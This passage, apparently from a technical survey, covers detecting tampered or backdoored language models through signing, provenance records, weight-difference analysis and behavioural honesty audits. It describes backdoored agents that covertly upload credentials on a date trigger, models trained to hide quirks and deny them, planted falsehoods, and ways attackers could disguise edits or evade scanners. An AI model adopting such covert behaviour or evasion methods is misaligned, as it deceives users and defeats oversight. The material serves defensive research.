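These demonstrations used hostile code, but a model with edited weights would have reached users in the same way, and it would have contained no malware for scanners to detect.

### Versions that change under the same name

A model can also change while its owner stays the same. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which keeps a history of its versions, and the usual software fetches the latest version by default. If someone steals the publisher's password and uploads an edited copy, projects that use the model will download it the next time they fetch the model.

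The remedy is to pin the revision, which means requesting one version by its commit identifier. This identifier is a hash that depends on the contents, so an attacker can't attach it to different files. Version names such as "main" or "v1.0.0" don't give this protection, because the publisher can point them at new files. Pinning also protects users when someone else takes over an abandoned repository name, because the new repository won't contain the requested commit.

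Few projects do this, though it takes only one extra argument in the code. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched 50,000 leading open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's Transformers library. They classed 1,618 (97%) as unsafe, 48 as partly safe, and two as safe. The survey measured exposure rather than attacks, and a project that downloads a model once for an experiment is at less risk than one that downloads it for every new server.

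Pinning only stops later changes. A developer who pins a tampered version will keep getting it, and one who distrusts the server still has to hash the downloaded files. Unit 42 advises companies with sensitive uses to check a model and then keep their own copy.

### Who signs models

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues observed in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025) that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face gave users no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained. NVIDIA has made the clearest progress. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue marks them with a badge, and users can verify the files with an open-source tool.

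OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, automatically signed each model during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity, so publishers had nothing new to learn. The signature would expose a false claim to be Meta. But it ties the model to an account, so a thief who took over the account could also get valid signatures. If a site let new owners take over old names, as Hugging Face did in Unit 42's tests, the signature would also need to identify the account by something more permanent than its name.

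IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. On Hugging Face, publishers can add a detached signature to a repository like any other file. Further support for signing may depend on the site's prospective owner, NVIDIA. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced in September that NVIDIA would buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Cornelißen (2026), in *Nvidia kauft Hugging Face, jetzt unterschrieben*, reports that the deal should close in the first half of 2027 if competition authorities approve it. NVIDIA would then control both the catalogue that pioneered signing and a hub with more than 3 million models.

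As long as most models are unsigned, an attacker can leave out the signature without raising suspicion. A missing signature is a warning only for users who know that the real publisher always signs, or whose company refuses unsigned models.

### What provenance would have done in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, attackers uploaded fake copies of Qwen2 to 31 repositories under seven accounts, Antipov reports. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and Hugging Face's automated scanners had not flagged it. If Alibaba signed its Qwen models, a server that required its signature would have rejected all 31. The account names already showed that the files did not come from Alibaba, but people evidently downloaded them anyway.

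The trojan-carrying "uncensored" models are a harder case because their publisher didn't pretend they came from a big developer. The publisher could have signed them under the account name it used, Mir2k, and the signature check would have succeeded. Pinning would have helped more, because the attacker added the harmful chat templates only on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). A user who had pinned an earlier version would have had the trojan on disk, but not the template the attacker used to tell people to start it.

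The fake Llama model was labelled a "tuned" version, so nobody would have expected it to carry Meta's signature. Much of what people download from hubs is the work of someone other than the original developer. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, counts 226,310 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and many of these hold conversions of models first released in other formats. For these models, the hard part is knowing whether the person who made the version is trustworthy, and a signature can't establish that.

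### Signed, but not necessarily honest

A valid signature shows that a certain person or organisation signed these exact files, but not that the model is honest. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

CoSAI suggests adding signed claims about the model, such as its score on a test. The signature would stop anyone else from altering the claim and would show whom to blame if it proved false, but it wouldn't make the claim true. Even an accurate score might not reveal a narrow edit, since such an edit can leave general test scores almost unchanged.

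If someone edits a model before it is signed, the signature will still be valid, and users who verify the files will only confirm that they have the edited model. CoSAI notes that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing at both points. If the model changed in between, the two records wouldn't match. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature alone can't reveal an earlier change.

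It also matters which company signs. CoSAI argues that signing completely removes the risk that a distributor alters a model, but this is true only if the developer signs the model and the user checks that the signature is the developer's. NVIDIA's catalogue shows its "signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and users check signatures in the catalogue against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check traces the copy back to NVIDIA, but users have to trust NVIDIA that it matches what Meta released.

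### Records for derived models

Hashes and signatures for an original model are of little direct use for checking models derived from it. Quantisation (storing the weights in a coarser number format to save memory), merging and fine-tuning all change the weights, so each derived model has a new hash and no longer matches the original developer's signature, whether or not anyone has added a malicious edit.

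A signed record of derivation would close part of this gap. Whoever makes a new version signs a statement that gives its hash, its parent's hash and the process used to derive it. If everyone in the chain does this, an inspector can trace a renamed legal assistant model back to the base model and see who changed it at each step. After an incident, the same records would help find every other model descended from the tampered one. A fine-tuner who hid an edit could still produce a valid record, but the signature would identify them.

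Sharif (2026) proposes a detailed version in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF that expires on 2 October 2026. For a quantised model, the record includes the hash of the original weights, the quantisation method, the hash of the conversion program, and the rounding error in each matrix. Sharif suggests rejecting models whose errors are unusually large.

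The draft needs more work. In its example, the largest error in a matrix is 0.0012 and the mean squared error is 0.00003. This is impossible, because the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the largest error, which is 0.00000144.

A low-rank edit could also pass the error check. Suppose an attacker changes every entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by 0.0005, up or down, in a rank-one pattern. For an input of length one along v, the edit's input direction, this adds an output of length 0.0005 × 4,096, or about 2. Rounding errors of the same size with random signs would add only about 0.03. The edit's effect on that input is 64 times as large, but a limit on the size of individual errors can't distinguish the two.

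Such a record is more useful for repeating the conversion. An inspector who has the original weights and the same program can quantise the model again and compare hashes. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a match proves that the converter added nothing. The same check works for many merges. It rarely works for fine-tuning, because the training data is often private and small differences in how the hardware orders its calculations can change the result. Repeating the conversion wouldn't expose an original built to turn malicious when quantised, a threat that Sharif's draft lists.

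### Ancestry tests when the records are missing

Most models have no signed history, and the parent named on a model's page may be wrong. In either case, an inspector can look for evidence of ancestry in the weights.

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they have the same design and learned from similar text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. An inspector can therefore test whether two models are related by correlating the matching entries of their weight matrices. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices with independent entries, the correlation would typically be about 1/4,096, positive or negative. A light fine-tune would have a correlation close to 1 with its parent.

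Real weights aren't independent, so the inspector needs a better way to estimate how closely two models could match by chance, such as shuffling. The hidden units in a feed-forward layer have no natural order, so if two models were trained separately, unit 10 in one has no connection with unit 10 in the other. The inspector compares the models as they are, then shuffles one model's units 999 times, comparing again after each shuffle. If the original order gives a closer match than every shuffled one, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000.

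Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can use the same fact, by reordering the units and changing the matrices before and after them to match. The model's behaviour stays the same, but the simple comparison no longer works, and the inspector would first have to work out which units correspond. Other rearrangements are possible, so failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one. The test would also miss a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, which could inherit that model's behaviour without sharing its weights.

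Even a clear result doesn't show that a model hasn't been tampered with. If an edit is 1% of the size of the original matrix and unrelated to it, the cosine similarity between the original and edited matrices is still 0.99995, so a tampered copy and an honest one would both count as descendants. The test also can't easily distinguish a parent from a sibling, because two fine-tunes of the same base model resemble each other too.

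A successful test can identify a probable parent model, even when the uploader named the wrong one or none. If a trustworthy copy of that parent exists, the inspector can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine the difference.

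## The case for comparing weights with a trusted original

If an inspector has a trusted copy of the original model, subtracting its weights from the suspect model's shows every change made since, including one aimed at a question no tester would think to ask. The difference is hard to interpret because it can contain billions of numbers, most of which may come from harmless training.

### From a difference to a few directions

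For each matrix, the inspector computes D = W(suspect) − W(reference) and applies SVD to D. Even without the SVD, knowing which matrices changed can help identify how the model was modified. A ROME edit changes one matrix, MEMIT changes a few in the middle layers, and abliteration changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream. An ordinary fine-tune often changes most of the model.

The next step is to measure how concentrated each change is, using D's stable rank. This is the sum of D's squared singular values, which equals the sum of its squared entries, divided by the largest squared singular value. It is a rough count of how many pieces matter. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 102/100, or 1.02, because one piece accounts for nearly all of the change, while three equal singular values give a stable rank of 3.

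The inspector can then work out what the edit does from the strong pieces of the weight difference, without running the suspect model. They can compare a piece's output direction with a truth or refusal direction measured on the reference, or check which tokens the output direction makes more likely. To interpret the input direction, they can run ordinary text through the reference and look for passages whose activations point along it.

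Rounding rarely hides a low-rank edit. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a typical rounding error is about 0.000035. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, random errors of that size have a largest singular value of about 0.0045. A rank-one edit that changes every entry by 0.0002 has a singular value of 0.82, about 180 times as large. Four-bit compression is a bigger obstacle because its errors are larger. If the allowed values are 0.007 apart, the largest singular value of the errors is about 0.26, which could hide a weaker edit. Compressing the reference in the same way before subtracting would remove some of this noise.

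An attacker can also disguise the weights without changing the model's behaviour, for example by reordering the hidden units. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) lists several other ways. One relies on the fact that each attention head uses its value matrix V and output matrix O only through their product. Replacing V with VG and O with G⁻¹O, for any invertible matrix G, changes both matrices but not their product. Subtracting the original weights from the disguised ones then gives a large, high-rank difference, although the model computes exactly what it did before the disguise.

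The remedy is to compare the products of the matrices instead of the separate matrices. Wolanowsky and colleagues offer a more general remedy, a neural network that processes another model's weights as a graph and is unaffected by such rearrangements. It halved the error of earlier graph-based methods at identifying which weights fine-tuning had changed, though only on small models. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) also point out in *Watch the Weights* that shuffling the weights to disguise tampering makes the suspect model differ from its parent by an unusual amount, which an inspector can measure.

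### The mark left by directional ablation

Plain directional ablation leaves a particularly clear mark. It replaces W with W − r(rᵀW), so the difference is

D = −r(rᵀW)

SVD finds a single piece. Its output direction is r (or −r, since SVD doesn't fix the sign), and its strength is the length of rᵀW. In the earlier example, r was (1, 0) and W had the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), so D has the rows (−2, −1) and (0, 0). The only nonzero singular value of D is √5, or about 2.24, and the output direction is (1, 0).

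The same r appears in every edited matrix. Suppose the inspector places the differences from all 65 edited matrices of a 32-layer Llama model side by side:

[D₁ D₂ … D₆₅] = −r [rᵀW₁ rᵀW₂ … rᵀW₆₅]

The combined matrix still has rank one, whereas 65 unrelated rank-one edits would normally give rank 65. Random directions in so many dimensions barely overlap, so 65 nearly identical output directions can't be a coincidence. Some models have many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated such a model, they edited each expert separately with the same direction, so even more edits share that direction.

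Once the inspector knows r, the formula predicts the whole difference from the reference weights. Subtracting the prediction should leave only rounding errors, and anything more is a second edit. This check would be useful for abliterated models, which are a good place to hide a false fact because their users expect the weights to differ from the original's.

The inspector can also learn what the edit removed by measuring refusal and truth directions in the reference and checking which of them r matches. A close match to a truth direction would be alarming, but finding no match would not rule out tampering with honesty. Ying and colleagues found several independent directions that separate truth from falsehood, so the inspector may not have measured the one that was removed.

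Ablation may be visible even without a reference. Since r has length one,

rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)(rᵀW) = 0

The edited matrix's output has no component along r, whatever the input. Finding this in one matrix is weak evidence of tampering, because trained matrices can have directions they barely use. Finding the same missing direction in all 65 matrices would be much stronger evidence.

To look for the ablated direction r, the inspector adds up W′W′ᵀ over all the matrices that write to the stream to get S. For any unit vector x, xᵀSx is the total squared strength with which the model writes along x. Ablation makes this value zero when x = r. The edited matrix in the example has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), so W′W′ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 9), and the value is zero along (1, 0). A clean model might also learn not to write along a direction that its normalisation steps discard, so an inspector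 would first have to learn what is normal for that design.

### What blurs the mark

In practice, rounding turns the exact zero into a small number, and many tools ablate only partly. Young gives the version W − λr(rᵀW), where λ sets the strength of the ablation. The difference between the edited and original matrices still has rank one and the same output direction, so comparing with the reference works as well as before. But the edited matrix's output along r is 1 − λ times the original. With λ = 0.7, 30% remains, and without a reference, r may no longer stand out among 4,096 directions.

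Norm-preserving variants rescale the edited rows to their original lengths so that activations keep their usual size. Let W be the two-by-two identity matrix and r be (0.6, 0.8). Plain ablation gives the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), with lengths 0.8 and 0.6. Rescaling both to length one gives (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The difference from the identity then has rank two instead of one, and the direction missing from the matrix's output changes from r to (1, 1)/√2. In a real matrix with thousands of rows, removing one direction usually shortens each row only slightly, so rescaling should make both signs of the edit less clear without removing them.

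The recipe for abliteration also varies. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compares two published abliterated models and finds that the Llama model follows the standard recipe, while the Gemma model also rescales the embedding matrix. Multiplying a matrix by a constant produces a full-rank difference, so the inspector would have to estimate the constant and undo the rescaling before looking for r.

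Other tools remove several directions at once. Some, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation for example, fit a rank-50 change with no shared direction, but the change is still concentrated because 50 is far below 4,096. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) examined 57 uncensored and 37 harmless models. A test based on activations had trouble with edits along several directions and with models that reason before they answer. The edits were still low-rank in the weights, and a detector that used both activations and weights missed only four of the 57.

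### Sparse edits and the row test

Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 needs a different test because it is sparse. It changed 6,092 of 2,779,683,840 entries, all in the embedding matrix and the output matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. On the eight ordinary prompts, the most likely next token never changed, and the KL divergence averaged 0.000015. As a rough comparison, two GPT-2 models fine-tuned in the same way with different random seeds differed by 0.0566, about 3,800 times as much.

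In Tanveer's row test, the most altered row scored 226.27 standard deviations above the average. This score is a poor measure of the edit's size. If only one row out of N changes, by any amount a, the average change is a/N and the standard deviation is about a/√N. The a cancels, so the score is √(N − 1). Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27. The score therefore shows that nearly all the change in one matrix was in a single row. A change a hundred times smaller would have scored the same, unless rounding had erased it.

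This makes the row test extremely sensitive to sparse edits. It flagged both of Phi-2's edited matrices, whereas a test for concentrated singular values flagged only one. A rank-one edit spread evenly over all the rows would produce no unusual row but a single strong component under SVD. Tanveer also built a backdoor in GPT-2 in the style of ROME and BadEdit, which scored 16.95 on the row test and the maximum of 1.000 for concentration. Another backdoor, designed to leave activations on clean text almost unchanged, scored 31.9 and 1.000. Running both tests takes little compute, and each can catch edits that the other misses.

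Phi-2 was also the attacker's best case. Tanveer tried to insert backdoors into 18 models. Eight produced the target text at his first setting, and two more did so when he doubled the size of each change. Of the six edited models he compared closely with their originals, only Phi-2 stayed within his limit for output drift. Phi-4-mini's perplexity rose from 33 to 10,894, which any user would notice.

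He then tried to evade his own tests by capping the row scores, spreading the changes over more rows or penalising concentration. None of the nine completed attempts produced the exact target text, but each ran for at most 5,000 steps, so an attacker who ran more steps might do better.

### Harmless training raises the same flags

All of these tests show that someone changed the model, which a checksum could have shown. Showing that the change is malicious is much harder. Tanveer used LoRA to train a backdoor into one copy of Llama-3.2-3B and trained another copy on harmless data with the same LoRA settings. His rule flagged both models. Their highest row scores were 14.64 and 14.08, respectively, and both runs changed 196 matrices.

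One answer is to compare the suspect model with a control model, a harmless fine-tune made in the same way. *SilentCall* tests this on Qwen3 agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The experimenters trained the agents to upload the user's credentials, without mentioning it in their replies, whenever the system date fell in 2026. They trained the control models on the same conversations without the malicious half.

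They measured drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares how the values in two matrices are distributed. It is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the share of one matrix's values below the cut-off and the share of the other's. They calculated it between each matrix and the matching matrix in the base model, and kept the highest result.

| Model | Control's drift | Backdoored model's drift | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
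|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The last column compares the models at equal steps, because the backdoored models had trained for about twice as many steps as the controls. The longer training accounts for some of the extra drift, but most of it remains at equal steps. A threshold ratio of 1.3 would separate the finished models, but the 8-billion-parameter model falls below it when the steps are equal. The experimenters trained only one control per model size, so nobody knows how much the ratio would vary between harmless runs. The inspector also has to know how the suspect model was trained, and a dishonest publisher can misreport this.

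The statistic would also miss a compact edit, because it ignores where each value sits in the matrix and can't exceed the share of entries that changed. Changing one row in 51,200 gives at most 0.00002, far below the smaller control's score of 0.0030. The statistic would have missed Tanveer's Phi-2 edit, which was obvious in the row test.

### What the difference responds to

A more informative approach is to work out which inputs activate the change. Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple reason to expect the weights to contain this information. Suppose someone trains a matrix on a single input v. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a matrix of the form gvᵀ, where g depends on the error at that step. After any number of steps, the total change has the form uvᵀ, a rank-one matrix with input direction v. Training a model on a trigger therefore stores the trigger's activations in the weight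 difference. Real training mixes many inputs, so the match is only approximate.

WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. It runs the suspect model on tens of thousands of ordinary conversations and records the range of the activations along each direction. It then flags any input whose activations fall outside these ranges. With t directions and n conversations, the chance that a new ordinary input causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n.

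The tests used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, and models trained to forget a subject. "Flagged" is the share of triggered or forbidden prompts that the method caught by the end of the reply.

| Altered model | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor with several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
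| Backdoors from full fine-tuning | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Trained to avoid harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

These are strong results for a method that needs no examples of the bad behaviour. The results on fully fine-tuned models are especially striking, because the method flagged most or all triggered prompts even in early versions whose backdoors had not fully formed.

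The weak result in the second row is the most relevant to targeted lies. Two of that model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already included their effects. Replacing the triggers with invented words raised the rate only to 69.7%, so common words explain only part of the weak result. Still, the natural trigger for lies about a company is its name, which is also likely to come up in ordinary conversations.

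Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to explore three ordinary chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what they had in common. Twenty-six directions in Qwen 2.5 concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models, and Qwen used emoji more often when tested. An inspector could look for an unexpected company or drug the same way. However, the method finds only what appears in the conversations, and it found no political directions in OLMo even though political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the training examples the researchers sampled.

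Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The backdoor in these experiments is close to dishonesty. The model answers correctly unless a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar measures its usual activation x on the reference, multiplies x by the difference D, and uses the length of Dx as the token's score. A high score means the fine-tuning changed how the model reacts to that token. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar compares each token's score with its average and spread across at least five harmless fine-tunes.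 After this correction, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in models from two families. Khilar compared the method with and without the correction in three cases, and it failed in all three without it. Training must also have moved the harmless models' weights about as far as it moved the suspect's. Two of six clean models trained at a different learning rate raised false alarms until Khilar rescaled the differences.

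None of the models had more than half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (chance is 0.5). An attacker who knew the formula could also train the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. Finding the trigger does not repair the model either. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

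### Keeping only the strongest piece

An inspector can also use SVD to build a new model and question it. To build it, the inspector keeps only the strongest rank-one piece of each weight difference and adds that piece to the reference. If someone gave a model a hidden habit and then trained it to deny the habit, the habit might be in the strongest pieces and the denial in the weaker ones, which the new model lacks.

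One trial tested this idea on the 56 models in AuditBench, a collection of LoRA fine-tunes whose hidden habits are known. The experimenters asked each truncated model 15 questions that invited it to reveal its habit, and GPT-5 made ten guesses at the habit from the answers. At least one guess was right for 85 to 98% of the models trained on documents describing the habit, but for only 18 to 38% of those trained on conversations that demonstrated it.

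One full model, for example, gave a bland answer about hedging too much. Its truncated version answered that it was too agreeable with people who mentioned certain employers, which was close to its real habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The gap between the two groups may mostly reflect how often the models confessed before any training in denial. At that stage, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the others 10.5%, so truncation may only restore an earlier tendency to confess. The weight differences in the document-trained models were also more concentrated, often with a stable rank between 1 and 2.

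A model with 52 separate quirks was much harder to inspect. Ten guesses could have identified at most ten of them, but keeping one piece per matrix revealed none, and keeping two or three pieces revealed three. A model with a single false belief has no habit to reveal, so the inspector would do better to ask the truncated model and the reference the same factual questions and look for disagreements.

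### Working from the edited weights alone

An inspector with a trusted reference can easily undo a ROME edit by copying the original matrix back. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* is about how much an inspector can recover without a reference.

The first task is to find the false answer that the edit promotes. The experimenters made 600 ROME edits to a model, each with a known answer. They trained one layer of the model so that, with an edited matrix in place and a meaningless fixed input, it would output that edit's answer. On new edits, the trained model output the edit's answer 99.4% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 96.5% for Llama 3 8B and 91.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell only slightly, or not at all, for kinds of fact that were absent from the training data. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, this method recovers "Paris" but not "the Space Needle". The inspector must also guess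 the editing method well enough to produce training examples.

The second task is to remove the edit, which may be possible by deleting the strongest components in an SVD of the edited matrix alone. ROME can favor the new answer so strongly that the edit is among these components. The strongest component had a similarity of 0.98 to the edit in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.20 in Llama 3.

| Model | Original answer restored, one piece deleted | Original answer restored, best number of pieces deleted |
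|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 95% (11 pieces) |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% (14 pieces) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% (15 pieces) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 63% (10 pieces) |

Newer models are harder to repair this way. Even with 15 pieces deleted, Qwen still gave the false answer in about a quarter of cases. Zhong and Raghunathan's method also gave uneven results when they applied it to a suspect model's weights without subtracting a base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

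Tanveer's scanner is meant to work with or without a reference. Without one, it tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and puts promising tokens into ordinary prompts. It labels a file "backdoored" only if the replies contain something like a request to run a program or download a file. For instance, a token with no ordinary use produced a request to open the calculator in one altered Llama model.

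Tanveer ran it without a reference on 22 files, five of them backdoored. It labelled four of the backdoored files "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious", so that label doesn't help an inspector tell clean files from backdoored ones. The four correct detections probably overstate how well it works, since Tanveer had adjusted the rules using the same files, and several of the backdoored ones were variants of one another.

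The main problem with using the scanner to detect dishonesty is that it looks for outputs such as commands. A ROME-style backdoor in GPT-2 produced ordinary text instead, and the scanner labelled the file "suspicious", the same label it gave the clean files. A model that lies about a drug would probably get that label too.

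## The case for testing behaviour

An inspector who suspects that a model lies about a drug can ask it about the drug. Supporters of behavioural testing think this is the right place to start, because a model affects its users through what it says. On this view, false answers mislead users whatever method the attacker used, and an odd-looking weight matrix does no harm if the model's answers are sound.

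Testing also requires no trusted original and no access to weights or activations. The inspector only needs to be able to send questions and read replies. Tricks that disguise an edit in the weights, such as reordering the hidden units, don't hide it from these tests because they leave every answer unchanged. However, an inspector can't ask every question, and a wrong answer doesn't prove tampering because untampered models make mistakes too.

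### Telling lies from ignorance

A model may give a false answer only because it doesn't know the right one. Honesty benchmarks therefore first test what the model represents as true, then give it a reason to say something else.

MASK contains 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Most concern a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The tester asks about it neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adds two related questions to check whether the answers are consistent. Separately, the model gets a pressure prompt, which might ask it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A second language model identifies the claim in each reply, and a program compares the claims. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

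Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. On the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which uses the 500 private examples, scores range from about 42 to 96 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 with extended reasoning. Open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 scored much lower, with 61.4 for Llama 3.1 405B, 53.0 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 51.9 for Llama 3.3 70B.

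These scores give the share of examples without a lie, so evasive replies and cases where the model has no stable belief both count in the model's favour. Together they make up about 25 to 35% of replies. This scoring can hide a planted falsehood, because direct edits such as ROME often leave a model's related answers inconsistent. MASK would then record "no belief" for the edited fact, and the model's score would stay the same or rise. An inspector who uses MASK should therefore read the examples classed as evasive or "no belief".

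A broad change in honesty affects the MASK score. When Góral and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards honesty, its score rose from 20.8 to 38.0 (they used a different judge, so their scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's). But a narrow change would fall within the margin of error, which for Llama 3.3 70B is about 5 points, or 25 of the 500 answers.

LIARS' BENCH consists of lies and honest replies from open-weight models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used four of its settings.

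| Setting | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Under orders to deceive, the model gives a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model tells a user with a stated harmful purpose that it doesn't know something it does know |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions |
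| Convincing game | The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself |

The first setting alone has roughly 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts for each of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Smaller models vary widely in how often they obey an order to lie. In the tests by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, the unedited Qwen2.5-3B answered honestly 81.7% of the time despite such an order, far more often than Llama-3.1-8B.

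The labels in such collections are open to dispute. EleutherAI points out that LIARS' BENCH labels one reply as deceptive even though it would fool no reader: it says Ankara is in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise", and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. Models trained to lie raise a different problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting. The models may have come to believe the falsehood or learned to produce it by reflex, though the difference matters less to an inspector who only wants to protect users.

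### Searching for an unknown behaviour

MASK and LIARS' BENCH test for lies on questions chosen in advance, but someone inspecting a suspect model usually doesn't know what to ask about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers this harder case with 14 hidden behaviours, including inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and casting doubt on AI regulation when specific laws come up.

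Each behaviour was added to Llama 3.3 70B with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, the kind of low-rank edit a tamperer might make. For each behaviour, one adapter was trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 documents that described it.

The resulting models often confessed when asked. To stop this, the experimenters used an automated attacker to extract confessions, had a language model rewrite the replies so that they revealed nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. One of the two forms of this training also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confession produced 56 models.

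The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and one special prompting tool, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
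| Chat and reply openings written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering of activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The special prompting tools make the model produce text outside its usual role. The agent can supply the first words of a reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text. These tools helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. On its own, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

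In one document-trained version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and raw text completion with a helper revealed it in 15. Simulated user messages were useful for testing a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because when asked to write the user's part, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

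Tools that read or change the model's activations did less well overall. On document-trained models with the weaker confession training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but with the stronger training they did slightly worse than chat alone.

How the attacker trained the model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A careful attacker could train a model the same way, so 22.2% is probably the better estimate of success against one. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger investigator might do better. The success rates also don't measure false accusations,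 because every model the agent investigated had something to find.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose an edit changes the answer to one prompt in 1,000. The chance that n random prompts all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, so a tester needs 2,995 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the chance is 63%. If the edit affects one prompt in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 prompts for the same 95% chance.

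A tester who receives an answer changed by the edit may still not notice it. Suppose the model gets 5% of questions wrong for ordinary reasons. Among 2,995 answers there would be about 150 ordinary mistakes and, on average, three answers that the edit changed, with nothing to distinguish those three. The tester could compare the error rates of the original and the suspect model, but would need to put roughly 750,000 questions to each to have an 80% chance of showing a rise from 5% to 5.1%.

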